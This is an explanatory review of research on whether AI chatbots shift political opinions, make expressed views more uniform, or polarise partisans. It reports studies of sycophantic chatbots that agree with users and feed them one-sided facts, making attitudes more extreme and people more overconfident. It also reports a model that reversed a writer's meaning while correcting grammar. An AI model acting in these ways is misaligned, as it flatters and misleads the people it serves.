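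The institute also tested a version of GPT-4o instructed to persuade and found no extra change in belief. This result is less reassuring than it seems because the model argued for a randomly chosen side and the comparison averaged over both sides, so successful persuasion in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

In a survey of British voters in the same paper, 47% of those who had used chatbots for political information around the 2024 election felt that doing so had influenced their perspective. Of these, 63% described the influence as liberal and 37% as conservative. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, but the imbalance is consistent in direction with tests of the models.

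American experiments also find little difference between chatbots and search. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey had people look into crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help, but not substantively more than those who used Google.

*DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt and colleagues, made a more demanding comparison, between the effects of chatbots and those of deliberative polls. Across 65 policy proposals, changes in opinion after chats were positively related to changes after deliberation, which suggests that the chatbots' influence was more like learning than manipulation. There was no such relationship among people who had chatted only about travel. The six models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, had very similar effects on opinion.

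That similarity suggests that the models' different leans mattered little, since Grok and GPT-5 should otherwise have left people with different opinions. The match with deliberation is less informative about slant. For example, deliberation might raise support for solar power by one point and for a carbon tax by half a point, while a chatbot raises them by one and a half points and one point. The chatbot would have pushed both answers half a point too far, yet the two patterns would match perfectly. Half of the topics were also about how chatbots should behave, and the researchers left out immigration because the available polls were out of date.

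### How long a shift lasts, and whether shifts add up

None of the experiments on ordinary models tested whether opinions stayed changed. The only figures come from experiments in deliberate persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Roughly a third of the effect of Lin and colleagues' chatbots remained, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai. The effect of a mild slant might fade faster, because it gives people fewer new arguments to remember.

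However, people often return to the same chatbot, and each conversation could add to the effect of earlier ones. If a third of an effect survives each month and someone has one equally effective conversation a month, the total levels off at one and a half times the effect of a single conversation. It levels off at about four times with one conversation a week, and nearly 28 times with one a day. The daily figure is hard to believe, because the tenth version of an argument surely persuades less than the first, and a user who has moved close to the chatbot's position has little further to go.

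There is some evidence from other technologies that repetition matters. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* describes experiments with simulated search results, Twitter posts and a voice assistant, in which people's opinions shifted further with repeated exposure to similarly biased content. But the researchers had biased that content on purpose. Karell told Dolan that the small effects of default summaries might also accumulate, and that nobody had tested this yet.

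A proper test would follow people for months while they used different chatbots for their own purposes. Luettgau and colleagues describe field data that link chatbot use to later attitudes and behaviour as "extremely sparse". In one of the closest studies to a field experiment, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters a chatbot called BallotBot around the November 2024 election, surveyed them three times and compared them with voters who used a digital voter guide. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions about the ballot measures and reduced their overconfidence. But it drew on the official voter guide, so the study tested the effect of access to information rather than of a commercial chatbot's slant.

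### Why a small shift could matter in a close election

An average shift of two points on a 100-point scale can change many votes or very few. If everyone moves by two points, hardly any votes change, because most people were not near the middle. If 2% of people switch from one end of the scale to the other and nobody else moves, the average shift is the same, but the winner's lead can change by four percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. The effect on an election depends on how many people near the middle cross it, and in Potter and colleagues' experiment the undecided voters moved most.

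Their result can serve as a generous estimate of the effect on an election. Biden's lead grew by 3.9 points among people who talked to a chatbot. In a Pew survey, 8% of adults said they were using chatbots for election information. If the same share of voters had such conversations, the lead across the whole electorate would grow by about 0.3 points, or by 0.1 if only a third of the effect lasted until polling day. A shift of 0.1 points would be too small to detect in an opinion poll and would not change the outcome of most races, but it could decide a very close one. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, a margin of about 0.01 points.

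Political advertising has effects of a similar size. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research in which the average advertisement moved vote choice by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Much of that effect cancels out because both parties advertise. A lean shared by most chatbots would push voters in one direction, so even a very small effect could tip the closest races to the same side each time. But if a default lean persuades nobody, as Aldahoul and colleagues' central estimate implies, it will not change a result however many voters use chatbots.

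## Does chatbot use narrow the range of views people express?

Ordinary chatbot answers seem to change few minds, but chatbots could still narrow public debate because people also use them to draft posts, letters and speeches. If many writers accept similar drafts, readers will see fewer distinct arguments, even if nobody has changed their opinion. This fall in viewpoint diversity across a population, called homogenisation, can happen while each person's own writing improves. The evidence for homogenisation is strong for text that models produce by themselves, moderate for what people write with a model's help, and weak for what people believe.

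### Four kinds of sameness

Suppose a town is debating a ban on phones in schools, and a hundred residents ask a chatbot to help them write to the local paper. Researchers could compare the chatbot's drafts to see how similar they are. They could also compare the wording of the letters residents send, or just the arguments, counting "phones distract pupils" and "nobody can concentrate with a screen in their pocket" as the same argument. Or they could ask the residents in private what they think of the ban.

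Sameness on one of these measures doesn't prove sameness on another. Similar drafts lead to varied letters if residents rewrite them. A hundred letters in the same polished prose can contain a dozen different arguments. If the letters all make one argument, the residents may still have had many reasons of their own but sent what the chatbot gave them.

Researchers usually measure the diversity of drafts and wording by average similarity. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related content get similar lists. A standard formula then treats the lists as vectors and scores each pair of texts, with 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. The higher the average score, the less diverse the collection. The method takes little enough computing to use on millions of texts, but it mixes topic, style and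 ideas. Two letters about the phone ban score fairly high just because they share a topic.

Counting distinct arguments is more relevant to debate, but it requires more judgement. A person or, often now, another language model has to identify each text's main claim and decide which claims match. Treating "phones distract pupils" and "phones lower exam results" as one argument will show less diversity than counting them separately. Measuring people's beliefs requires surveying them, ideally both before and after they use the chatbot.

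### Similar answers from rival models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence about model outputs. The study had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. The requests were based on real users' chatbot requests, such as asking for a motto or a product description. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by rival companies in China and America, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

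Jiang and colleagues paired answers to different requests to show what a low score looks like, and these pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison makes the models look more uniform than they are, since any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They measured the similarity of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. Even these pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of same-request pairs in the original study. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

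The original study's main example was that metaphors about time formed two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original answers by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in 3%, with the rest spread over many rarer images. The answers were therefore more concentrated than "two groups" suggests. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

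Neither team can say whether people would give more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so people might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting answers from paid volunteers for comparison, but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Fewer arguments on the same question

*Argument Collapse* compares essays by people and models on questions of public debate. The researchers collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the New York Times and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the Boston Review, a magazine of politics and ideas. They had five models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, write on the same questions. Another model extracted the arguments and judged which ones substantially overlapped. Its judgments of overlap agreed with those of human annotators 93% of the time.

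| | Human writers | Models given only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments with no match, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments with no match, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting reasons with no match, among New York Times essays that share a main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Essays that take a strong stance on a yes-or-no question | 76.1% | 63.4% |
| Essays that support the proposition | 49.7% | 56.1% |

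The first two rows compare samples of equal size, with no more than five arguments from each side. Among five human contributors to a New York Times debate, about three would typically make a main argument that none of the others made, while hardly any of five models from different companies would produce one. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models generated the argument that people should keep basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about hand-washing, advertisers who exploit social anxiety, and the purpose of religious purification rituals.

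The last row shows that the models did not all take the same side. They supported the propositions only a little more often than people did. But their reasons were less varied than people's and tended to be more general. A human writer might cite the flood defences that failed in Hurricane Sandy, where a model would refer to what "research indicates".

The figures for humans probably overstate how varied ordinary opinion is. The newspaper and the magazine invited their contributors, and an editor planning a debate has good reason to choose people who will disagree. A hundred randomly chosen adults would surely repeat one another more often.

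Users tend to tell a chatbot what they think instead of asking only the bare question, so the researchers also gave each model a particular contributor's main argument, tone and anonymised biography. When one model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its supporting reasons had no match, compared with 41.0% of the human writers' reasons. Users who supply their own conclusion will therefore get an essay that defends it, but probably with much the same reasons that others who share the conclusion get.

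Post-training may be part of the cause. The researchers gave essays to six automated evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences. All six gave higher scores to essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays than to those with a unique one, although for one evaluator the difference among human-written essays could have been due to chance. A developer who trains a model to raise such scores would unintentionally push it towards common arguments.

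### What happens when people write with AI

Essays that models write alone show what the models suggest, but people may not accept those suggestions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They barred 45 from using AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Their best-known finding is that extensive use led to a "nearly 70% increase" in essays that stayed neutral.

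That figure is a relative rise of 68.9% in the share of essays that took no side. It doesn't mean that 70% of the essays were neutral, or that AI made 70% of opinionated writers neutral. If, for example, 30% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, the share among heavy users would be about 51%.

The figure also excludes 28 of the 55 people who had access to AI, because they used it only lightly or not at all. It compares the remaining 27, who used it heavily, with the control group. The researchers assigned access at random, but the participants chose how much to rely on it. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness has more reason to let AI write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway.

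A fairer test would compare everyone who had access with everyone who didn't. The light users resembled the control group in other respects. If they also took sides as often as that group, the rise would shrink to about 34%. With only 100 participants, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Another weakness is that the researchers had a model judge each essay's stance and did not check the result against the writer's own answer to the question. Heavy users did say their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else.

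A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids self-selection. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using a human expert's comments. The students' own revisions had made small changes in many directions, whereas the models made larger changes that made the essays more alike and sometimes altered the writer's meaning. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

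The paper's further claim that models distort essays even when asked for minimal edits is overstated. Under the prompt it labels "minimal", the models had to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so a large change is to be expected. When the models had to revise only the grammar and did not see the expert's comments, the average shift was several times smaller.

The largest study of political writing with AI found that AI made people sound more opinionated, which seems to contradict the rise in neutral essays. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with three political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph about each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the person's rating, reasons or own paragraph, and the person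 could edit the AI's version. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them.

Readers judged the same writers to be more extreme in their opinions, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points, when they wrote with AI. The writers also seemed better educated and more optimistic. AI-assisted writers seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. The average distortion was largest when the model had only the writer's rating or list of reasons, but was still about half as large when it had the writer's whole paragraph.

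The two results can both be right, because the models had different information. Röttger and colleagues gave the model a position, and it argued for it fluently. Participants in the American study could ask for an essay on a general question without saying what they thought, and models often present both sides by default. AI help may therefore make people with an opinion sound surer of it, and people without one sound neutral. If so, readers would see fewer hesitant views, such as those of someone who mostly supports a policy but has a doubt she can't quite put into words.

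Some of this convergence is welcome. Writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unconfident gained about 18 points of perceived confidence with AI, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Weaker writers were largely catching up, so a person with a good argument but poor prose may now get a fairer hearing.

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. Yet most of them disliked the idea of AI making their views seem more extreme. In a follow-up, warning people about such distortions did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred. The researchers also built a system that generated several drafts and picked the one closest to the writer's stance. It cut the exaggeration by about half, but writers then preferred the AI version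 in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. It seems hard to remove the extremity people dislike without losing some of the confidence and clarity they like.

### From similar texts to similar minds

Sourati and colleagues make the broadest case, arguing that language models make language, perspectives and reasoning more uniform. A model trained to predict the next word favours common continuations, so unusual phrases and minority outlooks appear less often in its answers than in human writing. People could also come to see the step-by-step explanations that developers encourage as the only proper way to think, and rely less on intuition and analogy. Developers increasingly train new models on text from old ones, so each round could narrow the range further.

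Their review cites an experiment in which Indian participants who had AI help writing about subjects such as local food produced essays more like Americans', with fewer references to particular rituals and symbols. It also cites a decline in stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific writing. These findings concern wording and cultural detail more than political opinion. The review lists the lasting effects of relying on chatbots as an open question, because nobody has followed users for long enough.

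Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model the feedback loop mathematically in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their model, many users and one AI try to estimate some fact. Each user keeps collecting evidence and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines the users' beliefs. Users double count because they treat the AI's estimate as independent confirmation, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs. They become more confident, and the AI incorporates that confidence into the estimate it gives everyone.

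Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the AI's trust in each user, and *b* each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own evidence. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

and otherwise it reaches the truth. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough.

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users seems almost certain to meet that condition if the AI gives each additional user the same weight as the last. If it instead divides a fixed total weight of 1 among them, *a* is 1/*n* and the number of users no longer matters. The condition becomes *b* > 1, which means users would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to trust each individual less as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other outside sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

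They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether a Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending had harmed American politics. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read all their opinions, and then updated their own. On all four topics, the opinions clustered near one end of the scale. This shows that a feedback loop can collapse the range of opinion among copies of a language model instructed to listen to an authority. Human users differ far more from one another, and most also talk to other people.

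Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 real conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT's models for a year. They measured the diversity of concepts about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over the year, this diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, the fall after updates was statistically significant on two of six measures, but not on the main one.

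The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and even a clear decline would be hard to interpret. The messages show what people ask a chatbot about, which may reveal little about what they believe. Someone who starts by asking many kinds of questions and later uses the chatbot only to edit sermons will mention fewer concepts, even if they still hold all the same opinions.

### Does less varied writing matter?

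Chatbot use may narrow the range of views people express without narrowing the range they hold. The heavy users who said their essays weren't in their own voice evidently noticed that the text didn't fully reflect them. Deliberately slanted writing assistants did shift people's attitudes, but it is still unclear whether ordinary ones do.

Even if writers keep their own views when a chatbot changes their text, their readers may not encounter those views. If a landlord has an unusual argument against rent control and lets a chatbot replace it with a common one, she still believes her own argument, but her neighbours never hear it. By Mill's reasoning, an argument contributes nothing to debate if the people who believe it keep it to themselves.

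Chatbots may also show people arguments they would never otherwise have encountered. *Argument Collapse* asked each of five models for a varied set of essays. A typical model covered about half of the distinct main arguments that the New York Times contributors had made, and the five models together covered 74%. Few people could list half of those arguments on their own. The models also produced many arguments that no contributor had raised, such as the claim that an obsession with cleanliness keeps people from real human contact.

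Chatbots can broaden each person's view while narrowing the range of views the public expresses. Suppose there are 20 arguments about rent control, and each of 100 people knows two of them at random. Each argument will almost certainly be known to at least one person. Then a chatbot teaches everyone the same five. If people add these to the two they knew, everyone is better informed and no argument is lost. If they use the chatbot's five instead of their own, the other 15 drop out of the debate.

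The results for light users in the American essay experiment give some reason for optimism. These users mostly asked the model for information or advice, and their essays were about as varied as those of people without AI. Rare arguments are most at risk, since the five models together recovered 98% of the main arguments that several human contributors shared but only 68% of those that a single contributor made.

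A further objection is that blandness, such as a habit of adding caveats, does not in itself favour the left or the right. The models in *Argument Collapse* also took each side about as often as people did. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, replies that every way of combining people's preferences involves value judgements. If 60% of the people who rate answers prefer directness and 40% prefer caveats, a model trained on the average will learn to be direct, which suits the minority badly. A compromise between two familiar positions likewise leaves out anyone who holds neither, such as the contributor who wrote about purification rituals.

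That reply shows that bland answers disadvantage some people, but those people need not belong to one party. A model with no political lean could still give everybody the same three arguments, while a strongly partisan one could offer many different ones. *Argument Collapse* sorted its essays by whether they supported or opposed a proposition, and most of the requests in *Artificial Hivemind* had nothing to do with politics. To find out whether models omit conservative arguments more often than liberal ones, researchers would have to collect the human arguments that models omit and ask members of both parties which side each one helps.

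## Do shared chatbots draw opposing partisans together or push them apart?

If the main chatbots give everyone much the same arguments, Democrats and Republicans who use them may move closer together. But chatbots also tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which could push partisans apart. Experiments have produced both effects, mostly with chatbots that researchers had told to argue or to agree. Ordinary chatbots seem to leave partisans about as far apart as before, though they may moderate views on questions where people have no firm loyalty.

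### The case for moderation

The best-known argument that chatbots will calm politics is the data journalist John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026). He contrasts media that let almost anyone publish with media that few people can afford to run. He argues that the printing press and TikTok amplified radical voices, whereas radio and television gave elites and experts a monopoly (quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). He expects chatbots to work more like television.

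To test this, Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, each chatbot discussed each topic several times with simulated users, language models playing members of the public. Half of these users had no political background, and the other half had personas that matched the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch assigned the simulated users to chatbots based on YouGov polling about which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

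Burn-Murdoch reports that every chatbot moved hardliners away from the extremes. Grok drew people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. This held on average even when the chatbots knew the user's politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines are linked to autism, beliefs that are more common among people who post on social media than among the public. If he is right, chatbots with different leans need not divide a country, because each is closer to the centre than the hardliners who use it.

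### How much of the result is arithmetic?

As James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch averaged the simulated user's initial position with the position in the chatbot's reply, weighting the user's at 80% and the chatbot's at 20%. The analysis did not measure anyone's opinion after a conversation.

Suppose political views run from 0 on the far left to 100 on the far right, a chatbot is at 60, and each user moves a fifth of the way towards it. A conservative hardliner at 95 moves to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88, a left-wing hardliner at 5 moves to 16, and someone at 45 moves to 48. Burn-Murdoch found this pattern for Grok, which pushed most people to the right but moved the most conservative towards the centre. A chatbot at 85, which few people would call moderate, would also move the conservative hardliner inwards, to 93. The rule moderates anyone more extreme than the chatbot,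 even if a real person would not move.

On average, the chatbots' replies must therefore have been less extreme than the hardliners' own positions, even when the chatbots knew the user's politics. This finding describes the chatbots' positions and doesn't show that anyone's opinion changes.

Rosen-Birch rightly objects that the study Burn-Murdoch cites does not justify the 20% weight. His description of the study fits the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the researchers told models to persuade people and randomly assigned participants to one of eight rhetorical strategies. With a weight of 20%, the hardliner at 95 moves seven points after talking to the chatbot at 60. That is nearly as far as the most persuasive models moved people when told to persuade, and well above the shift from ordinary answers, which has been two or three points at most. With a weight of 2%, she would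 move 0.7 points.

His objection to simulated users is less damaging. Language models do make unrealistic partisans. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), the simulated users' opinions drifted towards neutral whichever model played them, and *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) notes that such agents generally avoid intense conflict. But by Rosen-Birch's own account, Burn-Murdoch used only the opinions his simulated users started with. Asking for their opinions afterwards would have ruined the analysis. Their mildness could still have a smaller effect, since a chatbot might concede more to a real hardliner who is angry and persistent.

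Rosen-Birch also says, wrongly, that the analysis ignores sycophancy. Burn-Murdoch did check what happened when chatbots knew the user's politics. But the averaging rule can't represent the harm critics fear. If a chatbot tells the hardliner at 95 exactly what she already thinks, the rule leaves her at 95, whereas a real person might become surer of her view and more extreme.

Another critic questions the scale itself. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on a British political blog, says the source data accentuated differences between Democratic and Republican voters and that the far-left position was essentially Barack Obama's. The blogger learned this from Burn-Murdoch on the social network Bluesky. If this is correct, some of the "hardliners" whom chatbots moderated were fairly ordinary Democrats.

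### Chatbots told to argue back

Experiments with real people show that a chatbot can bring opponents closer together, but the clearest results come from specially designed chatbots. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Participants chatted with a version of GPT-4o-mini about whichever of four issues they held the most extreme view on: guns, energy, the budget deficit or the war in Ukraine. One version argued against them bluntly, while another hedged its counterarguments, acknowledged their points and asked questions. A control group talked about firefighters instead.

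Both versions left people with less extreme opinions than the control group, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. This result depends on combining two experiments, and the groups did not differ significantly in the first one alone, which weakens the evidence.

The chatbot's manner had no clear effect on opinions, but people who talked to the version that listened felt considerably warmer towards those who disagreed with them than people who talked to the blunt one. The first experiment also included a version that was polite but asked no follow-up questions. People who talked to it felt about as warmly towards their opponents as people who had discussed firefighters, and clearly more warmly than people who had talked to the blunt version. So blunt arguments apparently made people colder towards their opponents while moderating their opinions.

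Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found that talking to a chatbot changed partisans' feelings about the parties without changing their opinions. In their experiment, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party or the other and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers measured affective polarisation as the difference in warmth towards the two parties, which averaged 47.5 points beforehand. Afterwards, it was 5.3 points lower among people whose chatbot posed as a supporter of the other party and agreed with them than among people whose chatbot posed as a supporter of their own party and agreed, mostly because the first group felt warmer towards the other party. A chatbot that posed as a supporter of their own party but disagreed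 with them lowered it by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt cooler towards their own party.

People's own positions on the issue did not measurably change. When 1,627 of them answered a second survey at least four weeks later, almost all of the effects had disappeared. The study also had no group that skipped the political chat, so part of the 5.3-point difference could come from agreeing allies making people more hostile to the other party, rather than agreeing opponents making them less hostile.

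In a third experiment, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, 2026) asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view. Most argued with a chatbot, while 58 wrote an essay alone. Among those who used the chatbot, people who defended their own view moderated more than people who argued against it, both in their opinions and in their feelings about opponents. Research on classroom debates suggests that arguing against one's own view should have the stronger moderating effect.

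This is probably because the chatbot always took the opposing side. Someone who defended gun control heard the chatbot's case against it. A supporter of gun control who had to argue against it heard the chatbot defend her own view. People moved more towards the chatbot's arguments than towards those they had to think up themselves.

Chatbots did no better overall than the essay in this experiment, although 58 essay writers are too few for a precise comparison. People who defended their own view against a chatbot were also less supportive of democratic norms afterward than those who defended it in an essay, so a warmer view of opponents doesn't guarantee healthier politics. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* describes two trials, with 811 and 838 people, that found similar limits. Persuasion by a chatbot moderated people's views for at least a month, but no more than persuasion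 by a human or a fixed text. It also led people to see their opponents as more morally similar to themselves, but not to share more money with them in a game.

### Chatbots that agree

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested the opposite approach in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate some users' opinions on gun control and to challenge others', and gave it no instructions for a third group. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

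*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.7 percentage points and raised people's certainty by 4. The challenging chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.3 points. The chatbot with no instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, though the researchers had predicted it would.

The third experiment separated the effects of flattery and information by having only some chatbots back up their agreement or disagreement with facts. Whether a chatbot agreed or disagreed made no difference to how extreme people's views were when it gave no facts. When chatbots did give facts, people who heard only supporting ones ended up with more extreme views than people who heard only opposing ones. Praise made the conversation more enjoyable, but the difference in extremity came from the one-sided facts. Participants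 were also poor at spotting bias, rating the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

Most chatbots are somewhat sycophantic even without being told to be, and Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether that is enough to polarise people. Their 1,500 participants faced decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as whether to invest money, give it away or support public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after chatting with a standard model, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

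The standard model gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet compared with no chat, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but still did not push people further apart than no chat did. Of 249 researchers surveyed before they saw the results, 82% predicted that talking to the AI would polarise choices.

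Conlon and Schwardmann think the model gave people enough new information to outweigh its bias. Suppose a woman leans towards a risky investment, and the chatbot gives her five arguments for it and three against. If she already knew four of the supporting arguments but none of the opposing ones, she learns one new reason to invest and three not to. The chats also made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

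Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that the original model's sycophancy was about average. Sycophancy did not rise steadily in newer models.

It is less clear how far this result applies to party politics. The two groups in each task leaned differently on one decision, and few of the decisions involve the kind of loyalty that guns or abortion do. On contested political issues, ordinary models have moved people much less. Rathje and colleagues' uninstructed chatbot had no significant polarising effect. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, conversations with ordinary models barely changed the gap between Democratic and Republican opinion. A chatbot's default answers probably moderate a first inclination more easily than a settled political view.

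Other research supports the idea that information matters more than flattery. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varied both in answers about ranked-choice voting, an electoral system that many people know little about. Slanted information had a strong effect on opinion, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. But a default chatbot doesn't always add useful information. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule, and an unmodified GPT had much the same effect as feedback that only confirmed their guesses. The same could happen to political users who ask a chatbot only for evidence that fits their theory.

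Sycophancy might also do more damage to feelings than to opinions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. After one interaction with a sycophantic model, people were less willing to take responsibility for a personal conflict. Iyer adds that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. A chatbot might give similarly one-sided sympathy to someone who complains about the "idiots" in the other party, but these experiments studied only quarrels between individuals.

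### Further apart but more polite

Ideological and affective polarisation can also move in opposite directions outside the laboratory. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They measured the change between the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and the three months after it, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. If liberals' comments had moved two points to the left one winter and five the next, this method would attribute the extra three points to ChatGPT.

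The researchers scored each comment's slant by its use of phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress favoured in 2021, such as "gun violence" or "gas prices". After the launch, comments by liberal-leaning users moved left and comments by conservative-leaning users moved right, each by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to +1. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. These changes are tiny, but most comments' slant scores are so close together that the change in slant was enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

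Wang and colleagues attribute both changes to how ChatGPT writes replies. If a user pastes in a post and asks for a response, ChatGPT tends to draft a polite one that agrees with the post. People on Reddit mostly reply to their political allies, so these drafts make the forum more partisan. Replies to opponents moved towards the opponent's side, but this only partly offset the effect. The politeness lowered hostility towards everyone.

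Comments that the researchers classified as human-written also became less hostile. The researchers suggest that users may have adapted to a calmer forum. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* provides a little experimental support for this. People who had used a chatbot that always agreed with them to prepare for a discussion then used more agreeable language with a human partner.

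The study's explanation is less certain than the trends themselves. Wang and colleagues could not see who used ChatGPT, so they labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted. But ChatGPT did not exist for nine of the twelve months in their data, so people must have written many of those comments unaided. The change in slant might also partly reflect comment length. A short comment may contain none of the listed phrases and score zero, while a longer one is more likely to contain some and score as partisan. The infrequent posters whose comments moved furthest from the centre also began writing longer comments.

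ChatGPT launched three weeks after the midterm elections, so the elections could also explain the changes. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with earlier, false launch dates, including one close to the election, and found no rise in polarisation, so the election is unlikely to have caused the change in slant. It could more easily explain the fall in hostility, since arguments might cool down after any campaign.

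Wang and colleagues stress that they measured what Reddit users posted, not what they believed or felt. A user can have ChatGPT remove the insults from a post and still dislike Republicans just as much.

### What determines the direction

The table compares these results by what the chatbot did.

| What the chatbot did | Opinions | Feelings or tone towards opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argued back bluntly | Less extreme | Apparently colder |
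| Argued back while listening | Less extreme | Warmer than after blunt arguments |
| Agreed while posing as a supporter of the other party | No measurable change | Warmer, but not a month later |
| Agreed and supplied supporting facts | More extreme | Not reported |
| Gave ordinary advice on everyday and economic decisions | Closer together | Not reported |
| Discussed political issues normally | Little or no change | Not reported |
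| Became available to Reddit users | Comments further apart | Comments more polite |

Opinions mostly follow the new information people receive, while feelings depend more on the chatbot's manner and whom it seems to represent. Partisans are therefore most likely to move closer together when they ask open questions about subjects they haven't thought much about and the chatbot volunteers points from the other side. Asking for only one side is most likely to push them apart. Even a model that isn't especially sycophantic can answer a request for five reasons why gun control fails with a page of one-sided facts.

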